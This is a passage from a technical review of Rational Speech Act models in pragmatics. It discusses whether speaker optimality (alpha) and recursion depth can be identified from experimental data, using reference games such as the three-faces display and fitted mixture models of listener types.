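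The same team extended the comparison to expressions of probability in *Meaning and Use in the Expression of Estimative Probability* (van Tiel, Sauerland and Franke, 2022). In the experiment, 255 people described vases of 100 red and black marbles with sentences such as "it is likely that the next marble will be red." One version of the model gave each of the 26 expressions analyzed a strict threshold, and the other gave each a prototype, with a fit that falls off in a bell curve on either side. Each version was tested with a literal speaker, whose choice of expression depends only on truth, and a pragmatic speaker, whose choice also depends on the listener's chance of guessing the number of red marbles. The team fitted the models to 195 participants and tested them on the other 60. The pragmatic speaker with prototypes predicted best. The pragmatic speaker with thresholds scored 6.4 points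 lower, within the standard error of 8.0. The literal speaker scored 13.8 points lower with prototypes and 63.2 points lower with thresholds.

This looks like the flatmate's case in real data, with strict meanings and pragmatic reasoning having the same effect as graded meanings, but the model's free "saliences" complicate that reading. Each expression has its own salience, which multiplies its weight in every state, just as a free cost would. Under a threshold, the literal listener gives the same probability to every state in which the expression is true. Raising that probability to the power α multiplies the expression's weight by a constant, and a different salience has the same effect. So with thresholds, the literal speaker can reproduce anything the pragmatic speaker does by using other saliences. The same is true of prototypes, because a bell curve raised to a power is a narrower or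 wider bell curve.

According to the printed formulas, α is non-identifiable in both pragmatic models, and each covers the same range of behaviour as its literal counterpart. The 57-point gap between the two threshold models therefore can't come from pragmatic reasoning as the formulas define it. It may come from the parameters' prior ranges or from how the models were fitted. Until the gap is explained, the comparison is weak evidence that speakers who use these expressions reason about listeners.

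Differences in α between groups can be easier to identify than α itself. If two groups share the same thresholds and saliences, the unknown saliences cancel when comparing how often each group uses each expression. *Bespoke Probabilistic Modelling Reveals Subtle Effects of Autism on Pragmatic Optimisation* (van Tiel, Franke and colleagues, 2026) reports that autistic participants as a group were somewhat less likely to choose the most informative quantity expressions, and interprets this as a difference in degree rather than kind. Reading it as a difference in optimality, however, requires assuming that the words mean the same thing to both groups and come to mind equally readily.

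### Is "not all" part of the grammar?

Degen and colleagues point out that a graded meaning is mathematically the same as a yes-or-no meaning that varies at random. So the casual speaker's 1/15 could mean that her "some" is compatible with "all" one time in 15 and means "some but not all" the other 14. On this reading, "not all" is usually part of what her word means, whereas the careful speaker leaves the listener to infer it.

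Linguists have long disagreed about which of these is right. On the grammatical view, a sentence with "some" can contain a silent "only", which makes it false if "all" is true. On the Gricean view, the sentence itself leaves "all" possible, and listeners infer "not all". A simple sentence about cookies can't settle the question, for the reasons above, but more complicated sentences may. In "Every alien drank some of its water", a silent "only" next to "some" would mean that every alien left some water. Reasoning about the sentence as a whole gives the weaker conclusion that not every alien drank all of its water.

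Franke and Bergen (2020), in *Theory-Driven Statistical Modeling for Semantics and Pragmatics*, ran an experiment and compared four models that differ in how many such grammatical readings they allow. *GI-RSA for Nested Aristotelians* describes the sentences as having the form "Q of the aliens drank Q of their water", where each Q was "none", "some" or "all". A silent "only" could be present or absent in each of three positions, giving eight possible readings. In the most permissive model, the speaker chooses a reading along with a sentence, and the listener has to allow for all of them. Franke and Bergen found strong evidence that the full range of readings may be needed. They still give reasoning a role, because the listener needs some way of choosing among the readings.

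People usually take "Mary came" to mean that only Mary came. Cremers, Wilcox and Spector (2022), in *Exhaustivity and anti-exhaustivity in the RSA framework*, show that the basic RSA model can predict the opposite when the listener already expects that someone else came too. Suppose Peter comes 90% of the time when Mary does, and the speaker can say "Mary came", "Mary and Peter came" or "only Mary came", all at no cost. With α = 1, a speaker who knows that both came says "Mary came" 47% of the time. A speaker who knows that Mary came alone says it only 9% of the time, because the literal listener would probably misunderstand her. A pragmatic listener who hears "Mary came" is then 98% sure that Peter came too. Raising α to 4 makes him more than 99.9% sure, so assuming a more rational speaker makes the prediction worse. Cremers and colleagues found no such effect in people, although participants'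 choice of message did depend on prior beliefs. The models that did best had the "only" reading built in.

Asherov, Fox and Katzir (2021), in *Reference games and the nature of exhaustification*, go further and argue that reasoning can't strengthen a message at all unless the grammar already does so. They start from published experiments, which they illustrate with crates of fruit. When one crate holds only a banana and another holds a banana and an apple, people who hear "banana" usually choose the first, in 75% of cases in one experiment and 96% in another. Adding a pear to the first crate and another to a third, empty crate leaves no crate with only a banana, so a silent "only" can't single one out. In the experiment that found 75%, the figure fell to 52% for the corresponding display.

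This contrast is less of a problem for RSA than it seems. With equal priors and α = 1, the model predicts 75% for the first display and 60% for the second, so it also predicts a large drop. The next step of the argument relies on the authors' own judgement that "banana" is unclear when one crate holds a banana and a pear and another holds a banana and two other fruits. A listener who expects the speaker to name a fruit in the crate at random would favour the first crate by only 60 to 40, and a preference that slight would be hard to notice by introspection.

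Their last example is harder to answer. One crate holds a banana and a pear, and another holds a banana, a pear and a third fruit. Asherov and colleagues judge that "the crate with a banana and a pear" clearly means the first crate, while "the crate with a banana" is unclear. Both descriptions are true of both crates. If the literal listener interprets the two descriptions identically, no value of α can account for this difference. Bergen, Levy and Goodman (2014), in *Pragmatic Reasoning through Semantic Inference*, prove that the basic model interprets two utterances with the same literal meaning identically at every recursion depth, regardless of utterance cost.

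### Working out the meanings from use

Bergen and colleagues studied pairs such as "John can finish the homework" and "John has the ability to finish the homework". The two plausibly have the same literal meaning, but the longer one suggests that he won't finish it. They explain this difference with lexical uncertainty, in which speaker and listener begin without knowing exactly what the words mean. The listener considers several possible lexicons and how a speaker would behave with each, then infers the word meanings and the speaker's intended meaning together.

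The flatmate's observer can also confuse lexical uncertainty with α. Suppose a pragmatic listener assumes α = 1 and thinks "some" is equally likely to be compatible with "all" or to exclude it. In an "all" situation, he expects "some" one time in three under the first lexicon and never under the second, or one time in six on average. When he hears "some", he gives the "all" state a probability of 1/7. A listener who is certain that "some" is compatible with "all" reaches the same 1/7 if he assumes an α of about 2.3. The observer therefore can't tell from a listener's interpretations whether he doubts the word's meaning or trusts the speaker to be careful.

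A learner who infers word meanings from a speaker's choices must also assume a value of α, and the conclusion depends on that value. A child might hear "all" in 20 "all" situations and never hear "some" in any of them. With α = 1, these observations are more than 3,000 times as probable if "some" excludes "all" as they are if it doesn't. With α = 4, they are only about three times as probable, because a speaker that careful would rarely use "some" in these situations even if its meaning allowed it.

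In *Testing counterintuitive predictions about cost-based inferences in learning*, Prasertsom, Smith and Culbertson modelled such a learner with α fixed at 1. The learner sees one word used five times for one meaning and a second word used five times for another, and has to decide whether either word could also have the other's meaning. When the words cost the same, the lexicon where only the first word has both meanings and the lexicon where only the second does each get a probability of 0.104. If the second word is made six times as costly (a cost of log 6 in the model), the lexicon where it has both meanings rises to 0.401, and the one where the first word does falls to 0.001. A speaker who could use either word for the first meaning would choose the first word 12 times out of 13, so its regular use is weak evidence about whether the second word would also have been correct. Regular use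 of the second word is stronger evidence that the first word lacks the second meaning, because a speaker who could use either would usually choose the less costly one.

To test whether people reason this way, the team had 80 participants watch a character, Jack, send messages to another character, Jill. The words were "gow", which took one second to appear, and "zopekilariki", which took six. Participants guessed which picture Jill would choose in reply. After they had learned one meaning for each word, one of the words began to have both meanings. The model predicts less surprise, and so faster responses, when the long word becomes ambiguous. Responses were on average about 50 milliseconds faster when the short word became ambiguous, but the estimate was too imprecise to establish the direction of the effect. Participants' ratings of the two lexicons showed no clear effect. Participants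 predicted how Jill would interpret words, not which words Jack would choose, so they may have had little reason to think about his effort. The result does not support the idea that learners assume a rational speaker, but it is only weak evidence against it.

In simulations, learning from the wrong kind of speaker measurably reduces accuracy. Naszádi and colleagues trained neural networks to identify coloured shapes from a speaker's descriptions. Some learners took the descriptions literally, and others reasoned about the speaker while they learned. The speakers had recursion depth 1 or 2 in the numbering used here. When all learners were tested with the depth-1 speaker, the literal learners chose correctly 80.7% of the time if they had learned from that speaker and 79.1% if they had learned from the depth-2 speaker. The reasoning learners chose correctly 84.8% and 83.2% of the time, respectively.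 Both kinds of learner did better after learning from the depth-1 speaker, so matching the learner to the speaker's depth does not fully explain the results. The depth-1 speaker used longer descriptions, which gave the learners more information about each object.

Reasoning seems to help mainly during learning. Adding it only at test to a network that had learned literally raised accuracy from 85.5% to 85.6% with the simpler speaker, and from 80.5% to 81.2% with the deeper one. That network had learned from easier displays, so these gains are only roughly comparable with the four-point advantage above.

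These simulations varied depth but kept α at 1 for both speakers and learners, so they don't show what happens when a learner misjudges α. The power rule suggests that this mistake could go unnoticed. The networks give each pairing of description and object a score, and doubling all the scores squares the literal listener's probabilities. A learner that assumes α = 1 can therefore imitate a speaker with α = 2 by exaggerating its scores, up to a factor for each description. If such a learner heard the careful flatmate choose between "some" and "all", it could predict her choices perfectly while treating "some" as a poor fit for an empty jar. If she could no longer say "all", the learner would expect "some" in 11% of "all" situations, when she actually says it in half of them.

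## Recursion depth against speaker optimality in a game with three faces

Naszádi and colleagues knew how deeply their simulated speakers reasoned because they had built them, but an experimenter who studies people doesn't have this information. A listener who leans strongly towards the pragmatic answer may expect a careful speaker, or may have reasoned through more rounds about a less careful one. Scontras and colleagues report that depth and α trade off in practice, which makes them unidentifiable. They credit the observation to *Rational speech act models of pragmatic reasoning in reference games*, a manuscript by Frank, Emilsson, Peloquin, Goodman and Potts that other authors cite under both 2016 and 2018. Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy reject this common view because, in their analysis, α determines the recursion's objective and depth only determines how close the recursion gets to it. Small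 games can be solved exactly, and their solutions support each view in turn.

### An exact exchange in the four-word game

In the four-word game, a depth-1 listener who assumes α = 1 gives the blue circle a probability of 0.4 when he hears "blue" and 1 when he hears "circle". A speaker with α = 1 who chooses her words for this listener uses those probabilities as weights when she means the blue circle, so her odds of saying "circle" rather than "blue" are 2.5 to 1. A speaker who addresses the literal listener has odds of 2^α to 1, so she has the same odds when α = log₂(2.5), or about 1.32.

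Both speakers split evenly between "blue" and "square" when they mean the blue square, so each word is as likely from one speaker as from the other. A depth-2 listener with α = 1 and a depth-1 listener with α = 1.32 therefore interpret every word identically, and both take "blue" to mean the blue square with probability 0.64. Qing and Franke's listeners also chose the blue square 64% of the time. With equal priors, α = 1.3 at depth 1 and α = 1 at depth 2 fit that result equally well.

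Similar exchanges exist for other values of α, because a listener in this game has only one number to vary, the chance that "blue" means the blue square. ("Square" works the same way by symmetry.) Two rounds at α have the same effect as one round at α′, where

2^α′ = ((3 + 2^α) / 2)^α

The table shows which α a listener must assume at each depth to choose the blue square a given share of the time.

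| Takes "blue" to mean the blue square | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Unlimited depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| 87% | 3.61 | 2.00 | 1.64 | 1.23 |

If a listener chooses the square 60% of the time, his α is between 0.76 and 1 at any depth from 1 upwards, so guessing the wrong depth causes only a small error in the estimate of α. If he chooses it 87% of the time, α is between 1.23 and 3.61, and the same wrong guess could almost triple the estimate.

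The exchange also depends on equal priors. If the pragmatic listener has the prior that Qing and Franke measured, which strongly favours the green square, then with α = 1 he gives the blue square a probability of 0.39 after "blue" and 0.24 after "square". A speaker who allows for this should call the blue square "blue" about 61% of the time, whereas a speaker who addresses a uniform literal listener says "blue" half the time at every α. The real speakers said "blue" 44% of the time, which is no evidence of a second round of reasoning, although a preference for shape words could be masking its effect.

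### Three faces

Vogel and colleagues (2014) ran an online game in which one word distinguishes listeners by recursion depth alone. In one version, the display has a face with only a mustache, one with glasses and a mustache, and one with a hat and glasses. The speaker may say "mustache", "glasses" or "hat", and each word is true of every face that has that feature.

A speaker who means the plain mustache face can only say "mustache". If she means the face with glasses and a mustache, she can say "glasses" or "mustache", and each leaves the literal listener with a 1/2 chance of finding it. She therefore says each half the time, whatever her α. When a depth-1 listener hears "mustache", he gives the plain mustache face a probability of

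1 / (1 + 1/2) = 2/3

at every α. He needs to know α only to interpret "glasses", because a speaker who means the face with the hat could have said "hat".

A second round of recursion changes this. At α = 1, the depth-1 listener gives the face with glasses and a mustache a probability of 0.6 after "glasses" but only 1/3 after "mustache". A speaker addressing this listener therefore says "mustache" for that face with probability (1/3) / (0.6 + 1/3) = 5/14. After hearing "mustache", a depth-2 listener gives the face with only a mustache a probability of 1 / (1 + 5/14) = 14/19, or about 0.74.

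| Depth | α | "Mustache" means the plain mustache face | "Glasses" means the face with glasses and a mustache |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1.81 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 1.26 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

An experimenter who presents only the word "glasses" can't distinguish depth 1 with α = 1.81 from depth 2 with α = 1. She can if she also presents "mustache", but the two predictions for that word differ by only seven percentage points, so she needs about 340 responses to it for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. She needs only about 95 responses if she instead asks speakers to describe the face with glasses and a mustache. They should say "glasses" half the time at depth 1 and 64% of the time at depth 2 with α = 1. This assumes that people don't simply like one of the words better.

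Depth 2 and depth 3 are much harder to separate. The last two rows of the table match for "glasses" and differ by about two points for "mustache". Even an experimenter who knew the exact response rate for "glasses" would need about 3,000 responses to "mustache" to tell the two depths apart. In this game, listeners' choices therefore identify depth in principle, but only weakly beyond the first round.

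These results hold only if the priors are equal. At depth 1, hearing "mustache" doubles the listener's prior odds for the plain mustache face. A listener who expects speakers to mean that face 1.4 times as often as the one with glasses and a mustache therefore already gives it a probability of 0.74 after one round of reasoning. Measuring the prior is as important here as it was in the four-word game.

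They also need listeners who follow the model without extra noise. Suppose a depth-2 listener with α = 1 stops thinking about the speaker on 30% of trials and picks at random between the two faces that fit the word. His average for "mustache" drops back to 0.67 and his average for "glasses" to 0.63, matching a depth-1 listener with α = 1.31. A group of 30% literal listeners and 70% depth-2 listeners would have the same averages, so differences between people can also be mistaken for a change in depth. Trials with the word "hat", which fits only one face, would reveal whether listeners sometimes click on any face at all, but would not reveal either of these problems.

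### What the recursion maximises

The objection to the trade-off starts from a different question, namely whether speakers and listeners are optimising anything as they go through the rounds. *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning* gives a proof that they are. Each round raises the following quantity or leaves it unchanged:

G = H(U | M) + α · E[V]

E[V] is the expected utility, which is the average logarithm of the probability the listener gives to the intended meaning when words have no cost. H(U | M) is the entropy of the speaker's choice of word once her meaning is fixed. It is zero if she always uses the same word for the same meaning and highest if she picks words at random. Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy interpret high entropy as low effort, since choosing a word precisely takes more care than saying whatever comes to mind.

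The proof treats the two agents in turn. For a given listener, the RSA speaker's formula gives the choice of words that maximises G. For a given speaker, Bayes' rule gives the interpretation that maximises G. The listener can't affect the speaker's entropy, so his step never lowers expected utility. The speaker's step can lower it, because she may give up some utility for more randomness, and α determines how much.

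The two pins from the discussion of "small" and "big" show how this works. There the literal listener favours the right pin by 4 to 1. The game is symmetrical, and each round simply raises these odds to the power α. After t rounds they are

4^(α^t) to 1

| α | Right pin at depth 1 | Depth 5 | Unlimited depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

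When α is below 1, a listener who reasons further understands less, until he is guessing. The effect reverses above 1 because of how G depends on H. In this game, the speaker and the listener at the same depth have the same probabilities, so the expected utility is −H and G is (1 − α) · H. G is therefore largest under random choice, where H is largest, if α is below 1, and under perfect communication, where H is zero, if α is above 1. At α = 1, G is zero whatever the speaker does.

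Zaslavsky and colleagues prove the general result for games with costless words, equally likely meanings, as many words as meanings, and graded meanings that are always above zero. With K meanings, the highest possible G is (1 − α) · log K for α up to 1, and a random speaker reaches it. For α above 1, the maximum is 0, and a perfectly informative speaker reaches it. In their simulations of a graded version of the three-faces game, expected utility fell with depth at α = 0.9 and rose at α = 1.2. Their shorter paper, *Emergence of Pragmatic Reasoning from Least-Effort Optimization*, concludes that α "does not simply trade off" against depth.

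The word "simply" matters because depth and α also trade off perfectly in the pins example. The odds depend on them only through α^t, so a listener with α = 1.5 and depth 2 is observationally equivalent to one with α = 2.25 and depth 1. When α is below 1, an extra round has the effect of lowering it, so a listener with α = 0.9 and depth 2 matches one with α = 0.81 and depth 1. No number of rounds can make a listener with α below 1 match one with α above 1. At α = 1, depth makes no difference, so nobody could estimate it. The proof therefore refutes the idea that more depth always works like a higher α, but it doesn't show that data can separate the two.

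It also corrects the belief that more recursion always helps listeners. In *Understanding the Rational Speech Act model*, Yuan, Monroe and colleagues (2018) simulated games with 10 to 50 words and as many meanings, in which each word had a 10% chance of being true of each meaning. They generated 200 games of each size, set α to 1 and ran up to 50 rounds. Listeners always identified the intended meaning more often with more rounds, though most of the gain came in the first few. Zaslavsky and colleagues suggest that earlier simulations missed a possible decline because they started from speakers whose choices were already quite random and could not become much more so.

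### Strict meanings change the picture

The original three-faces game has strict, yes-or-no meanings, so its speakers can't become completely random without saying false things. Greater depth therefore helps even when α is below 1. At α = 0.9, the depth-1 listener assigns probability 0.67 to the plain mustache face after "mustache" and 0.59 to the face with glasses and a mustache after "glasses". As depth increases without limit, these probabilities approach about 0.85 and 0.83. Zaslavsky and colleagues find the same pattern in their simulations with strict meanings, where the recursion converges to a lower expected utility for α below 1 than for α of 1 or more.

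An α above 1 doesn't guarantee certainty either, if the game doesn't meet the conditions of the proof. In the four-word game, which has three objects, the probability that "blue" means the blue square levels off at 0.71 as the rounds increase when α = 1.1. The extra word lets the speaker who means the blue square vary her choice, and the value of this randomness means the balance described in the proof no longer holds. So α = 1 doesn't separate good communicators from bad ones in every game, and an estimate of α = 0.9 in one experiment doesn't mean that people would end up choosing words at random if they thought harder.

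### What the fits to people show

Zaslavsky and colleagues dislike RSA's reward for randomness. They illustrate the problem by adding the word "friend", which is true of all three faces. At α = 0.5, the optimal RSA speaker uses all the words almost equally often. A speaker who wanted to avoid effort would more plausibly say "friend" every time, which requires no decision. At α = 3, the optimal RSA speaker alternates between "friend" and another word for one of the faces, because this raises her entropy without confusing the listener.

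They propose a variant, RD-RSA, named after rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with compressing messages at some loss of accuracy. Instead of rewarding entropy, it penalises the amount of information that the speaker's words carry about her meanings. The only change to the speaker's formula is that she multiplies each word's weight by how often she used that word in the previous round:

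S_t(u | m) ∝ S_{t−1}(u) · exp(α · V_{t−1}(m, u))

At α = 1, this cancels the effect of further recursion. By Bayes' rule, the listener divides the speaker's probability for a word by the overall frequency of that word. The next speaker multiplies by the same frequency, which restores the previous speaker's probabilities.

Zaslavsky and colleagues fitted ordinary RSA and RD-RSA to Vogel and colleagues' three-faces data, with equal priors and no costs. Ordinary RSA fitted best at α = 0.9 and depth 1, where its predictions correlated at 0.98 with people's choices. RD-RSA fitted best at α = 1.2 and depth 5, with a correlation of 0.97. Zaslavsky and colleagues describe the two predicted listeners as very similar.

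The two settings belong to different models, so this is not the trade-off they reject, in which a different α compensates for a different depth. Ordinary RSA at α = 1.2 and depth 5 would give the favoured face a probability of 0.93 after both "mustache" and "glasses", far from the 0.67 and 0.59 of its best fit. The result is arguably more troubling for anyone who wants to count the steps in human reasoning, because the same choices indicate one round of reasoning under one speaker formula and five under another, and the fits give almost no reason to prefer either formula.

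Correlations are as poor a guide to depth as to α. With α = 1, the listeners at depth 1 and depth 2 differ by seven percentage points on "mustache" and nine on "glasses". Yet their probabilities correlate at 0.99 across all nine pairs of word and face, because they agree on easy cases such as "hat". Even the listener at α = 1.2 and depth 5 correlates at 0.89 with the listener at α = 0.9 and depth 1. The difference between correlations of 0.98 and 0.97 is therefore very weak evidence about how people reason.

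In *Regularized Conventions*, Jacob, Farina and Andreas (2023) compared the models on a broader set of judgments, from four reference games in the manuscript by Frank and colleagues. They plotted the correlation with people's judgments for α between 0 and 5 at each depth from 1 to 4, and marked the best α at each depth. Each column of the table below gives the correlations at the best settings for one game, labeled with Jacob and colleagues' name for it.

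| Model | All four games | SIMPLE | COMPLEX | TWINS | ODDMAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal listener | 0.736 | 0.701 | 0.839 | 0.976 | 0.950 |
| RSA | 0.951 | 0.960 | 0.947 | 0.976 | 0.950 |
| RD-RSA | 0.950 | 0.960 | 0.944 | 0.990 | 0.950 |
| Regularized conventions | 0.960 | 0.960 | 0.982 | 0.976 | 0.950 |

Pooling several games makes sense because two settings that coincide in one game need not coincide in another. But ODDMAN doesn't help, because every model, including the literal listener, scores the same on it. On TWINS, RSA does no better than the literal listener. The evidence for reasoning about speakers comes mainly from SIMPLE and COMPLEX, where RSA and RD-RSA are practically tied. Zaslavsky and colleagues also used data from a condition called Complex and reported 0.98 for RSA, so the two papers must differ in their data, their scoring or the settings behind these figures.

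Jacob and colleagues propose a model with no depth parameter. Its speakers and listeners look for strategies that are close to both a successful convention and the default meanings of words, and two weights control how closely each of them sticks to the defaults. Jacob and colleagues object to recursive models because their predictions can depend heavily on where the recursion starts and how long it runs. Their alternative removes the question of depth, but the two weights are also free parameters, and a researcher would have to ask whether the data can identify them. The model's advantage over RSA is also small. In the 2024 version of *Regularized Conventions*, they claim to improve on the best RSA-type predictions in three of the four games. By the correlations, their model does better only on COMPLEX, ties on SIMPLE and ODDMAN, and does worse than RD-RSA on TWINS.

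Natural descriptions may be even less informative about α and depth. Jacob and colleagues also used 46,994 utterances from 948 games in which one player described a colour and another tried to pick it out of three. They trained a neural network as the literal listener and added pragmatic reasoning to it. On the test set, the literal listener identified 83.3% of the colours, and RSA and RD-RSA each identified 83.4%. Since adding pragmatic reasoning at the chosen α and depth raised accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point, we can hardly use accuracy on these data to distinguish one combination of α and depth from another.

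Frank and colleagues' warning therefore holds for most of the data that researchers actually have, although it isn't true of the model in general. Zaslavsky and colleagues are right that depth and α do different things, and a researcher who ignores this will make mistakes when she moves to a new game. Suppose she fits the four-word game perfectly with depth 1 and α = 1.32, when her listeners really have depth 2 and α = 1. In the three-faces game, she predicts that 67% of them will choose the plain mustache face after "mustache", but 74% do. With the two pins, she predicts that 86% will choose the right one, but only 80% do, because at α = 1 their second round of reasoning has no effect on graded words.

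## Estimating how deeply individual players reason

The fits to the three-faces game treated all players as identical listeners, but a group's average may not match any of its members. Suppose half the listeners in the four-word game are literal and choose the blue square half the time after "blue", while the other half trust the speaker completely and always choose it. The group as a whole chooses it 75% of the time, as would a group in which everyone reasons at depth 1 and assumes an α of about 2.3.

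If each person answers only once, the two groups produce the same distribution of answers, so one-trial experiments like the first three by Sikos and colleagues can't distinguish them on any given word. With twelve answers per person, the groups are easy to tell apart. About 50 in 100 people in the mixed group choose the square every time, compared with about 3 in 100 in the uniform group. About 31 in 100 in the mixed group choose it six times or fewer, compared with about 5 in 100 in the uniform group.

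Repeated answers show that people differ, but not necessarily that they differ in depth, because a player who ignores the speaker makes the same choices as one who expects an α of 0. To estimate depth, an experimenter also needs displays on which shallow and deep reasoners choose differently.

### Simple and complex displays

Degen and Franke (2012) designed two such displays in *Optimal Reasoning About Referential Expressions*. The objects are robots and monsters with hats or scarves, and the speaker can send a picture of either kind of monster or of a red or blue hat. She has no message for "robot" or "scarf".

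In an example of the simple display, a robot and a green monster both wear red hats, and the message is "red hat". The listener should choose the robot, because a speaker who meant the monster could have sent "green monster". This is the cookie problem with the robot in place of the "some but not all" state. In the complex display, one green monster wears a red hat, another wears a blue hat, and a robot wears a red hat. The message is "green monster", and the pragmatic answer is the monster with the red hat, because a speaker who meant the other monster could have sent "blue hat". For the listener, this is the same problem as interpreting "blue" in the four-word game.

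A listener can solve the simple display by counting the messages that fit each object. Only one fits the robot and two fit the monster, so even a speaker who picks true messages at random sends "red hat" twice as often for the robot as for the monster. On the complex display, two messages fit each monster, so the listener has to consider which of them a speaker would find useful.

About 30 people took part as listeners and 28 as speakers, each completing six trials with simple displays and six with complex ones. Listeners chose the pragmatic answer 79% of the time on simple displays and 54% on complex ones. Speakers chose it 95% and 50% of the time, respectively. Degen and Franke compared each person with idealised players, without estimating α. These players respond perfectly to the level below them, so they should choose the pragmatic answer either always or half the time. Most listeners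 did not seem to fit either pattern.

But six trials are too few for that comparison. A listener who guesses between two objects gets exactly three out of six only 31% of the time, so many of the listeners who fitted neither pattern may have been guessing. On the complex displays, two speakers chose the pragmatic message five times out of six, about as many speakers as would do so by guessing.

Degen, Franke and Jäger (2013), in *Cost-Based Pragmatic Inference about Referential Expressions*, estimated depth of reasoning and closeness to rationality together. They taught people an invented language, then used the same two displays with 48 listeners and 48 speakers. Another 240 listeners played a version that had words for "robot" and "scarf", some of which were longer and so took more effort to spell out. In the first experiment, listeners chose the pragmatic answer 66% of the time on simple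 displays and 50% on complex ones.

Degen and colleagues' model assumes that people's levels of reasoning follow a Poisson distribution with mean τ. A second parameter, λ, has the same role as α, except that it multiplies the chance of success instead of its logarithm. The best fit was τ = 0.625 and λ = 4.8 for listeners, and τ = 0.818 and λ = 8.9 for speakers. If the distribution is read as shares of people, 54% of listeners are at level 0, 33% at level 1 and 13% at higher levels. The model's predictions correlated with the data at 0.99, but Degen and colleagues report no intervals around these estimates.

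The critical trials alone would leave wide intervals around the estimates. With level-0 players included, the formulas for these trials predict about 65% correct answers on simple displays and 51% on complex ones at the published values for listeners. They predict the same percentages when τ is 1 and λ is 3.7. The two settings differ mainly on the easy trials, where only one object fits the message. There, the published values predict about 98% correct answers, and the alternative predicts about 94%. The estimate of depth therefore depends heavily on how often people clicked the wrong object on easy trials. Those errors are informative about depth only if the same λ governs both them and choices that require reasoning.

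### Sorting people into types

Franke and Degen (2016), in *Reasoning in Reference Games*, returned to pictorial messages and doubled the number of critical trials to 12 of each kind. They recruited 60 people for each role and dropped the 15% who made the most errors, which left 51 listeners and 50 speakers. Their model assumes that each person has one fixed type throughout the experiment and estimates the share of each type in the population.

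The table describes the three types of listener. The middle columns show how often each type should choose the pragmatic answer, calculated from the model's formulas using the estimated λ of 5.9 and equal priors.

| Type | Expects a speaker who... | Simple | Complex | Estimated share (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | (ignores the speaker) | 49% | 49% | 30% (17 to 44%) |
| Exhaustive | picks any true message at random | 86% | 49% | 56% (41 to 70%) |
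| Gricean | usually picks the most useful message | 98% | 97% | 14% (5 to 24%) |

The Gricean type is the depth-1 listener of RSA, and only about one listener in seven seems to belong to it. You can't tell this from the averages. Real listeners chose the pragmatic answer 77% of the time on simple displays and 57% on complex ones. The mixture in the table produces about 77% and 55%, and a uniform population of depth-1 listeners with α = 1 would produce 75% and 60%. Franke and Degen also fitted a one-type RSA model to the averages from both roles, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.997 with those averages.

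For listeners, λ was only 1.6 in the one-type fit, against 5.9 (5.4 to 6.3) in the mixture, so a varied group can look like a uniform group with a fairly low α. Part of the gap arises because λ in the mixture also controls how often literal and exhaustive listeners click on objects that don't fit the message, and it must be higher to keep those clicks rare.

Speakers were more alike. The model classed 84% of them (74 to 94%) as ordinary RSA speakers, who address a literal listener, 12% (4 to 21%) as literal, and 4% (0 to 10%) as one level above ordinary. The highest type was the most probable one for only one person out of 50.

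Franke and Degen compared models using Bayes factors, which are ratios of how probable the data are under two models, averaged over each model's parameter values. The listener data were about 36 billion times less probable under a model with 95% Gricean types than under one that allowed any mixture of types. The speaker data were about four times more probable under a model with 95% ordinary RSA speakers than under the free mixture, but about 250 times less probable under a model with 99%. These figures are approximate, but the listener ratio is so large that the imprecision hardly matters.

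These numbers rule out a nearly uniform population of Gricean listeners, but they don't establish that people differ in depth. The random speaker whom the exhaustive listener imagines is an RSA speaker with α = 0, so the exhaustive listener can also be described as a depth-1 listener who expects careless speakers. By Bayes' rule, such a listener favours the robot by 2 to 1 on the simple display. In the fitted model he chooses it by about 7 to 1, so he is also more decisive than his beliefs warrant.

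Franke and Degen argue that differences in λ could not replace the types, because no single type can imitate all the others by varying λ. This holds in their model, where a Gricean listener chooses each object with the probability he assigns to its being the right one, but not if each listener has both an α he expects of speakers and a decisiveness of his own. A depth-1 listener with no decisiveness picks at random among the objects that fit, as a literal listener does. With high decisiveness, he matches the exhaustive type if α = 0 and the Gricean type if α is high. The same choices can therefore be explained by most listeners reasoning less deeply than RSA supposes or by most listeners expecting speakers to choose carelessly.

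They concede that a deeper type with λ near 0 can imitate a level-0 player, but they call this uninteresting when the question is which concept describes people rather than which formula fits. But how to tell the two apart is the main question for anyone who wants to know what listeners believe about speakers.

### Depth as a hidden runtime

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, treat depth as how long an agent thinks before acting, and infer it together with the agent's goals. Their motivating example is an agent that prefers an orange star to a blue one. In a maze where the route to the orange star is easy to find, the agent goes there. In a second maze the route is hard to find, and the agent goes to the blue star instead, even though the best route to the orange star is no longer than in the first maze. A model that only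 adds noise to the values of the options can't explain the change, since those values are the same in both mazes.

Their model works as follows. At each step, agent i draws a budget β from his own distribution, which the parameters η_i describe. He runs some reasoning procedure for β steps, stops, and acts on the result. The modeller sees the action a in the situation s but not the budget, and so adds up the possibilities:

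P(a | s) = Σ_β p(β | η_i) · π(a | s; R, β)

R stands for the rewards the agent is pursuing, and π is the probability that an agent with those rewards and that budget takes the action. The modeller looks for the R and η_i that make the recorded actions most probable. If each step of the procedure builds on the one before, a single run up to the largest budget also gives the answers for all the smaller ones, which is faster than starting afresh for each budget. RSA has this property because it computes each speaker or listener from the previous one.

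In the first test, simulated agents moved through mazes with five exits of different value. They looked a fixed number of moves ahead (1, 2, 5, 10 or 20), used a rule of thumb to score the positions they could reach, and favoured moves with higher scores. The fitted budgets matched the true ones almost perfectly. The model predicted 44% of the agents' next moves, compared with 20% for a model with noise alone. Models with the search depth fixed at 20 and 0 predicted 16% and 5%.

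This shows only that the budgets are identifiable if the agents search as the model supposes, because Jacob and colleagues generated the agents from the same model they fitted, including its rule of thumb. An agent who searches the whole maze but puts little value on distant exits would also give up on the orange star, and the fitted budget would presumably be small. *More Than Irrational* (2025) studies another kind of agent, one with limited memory. A recovery test within one family of models can't rule out the others, and inverse reinforcement learning has a general result to the same effect.

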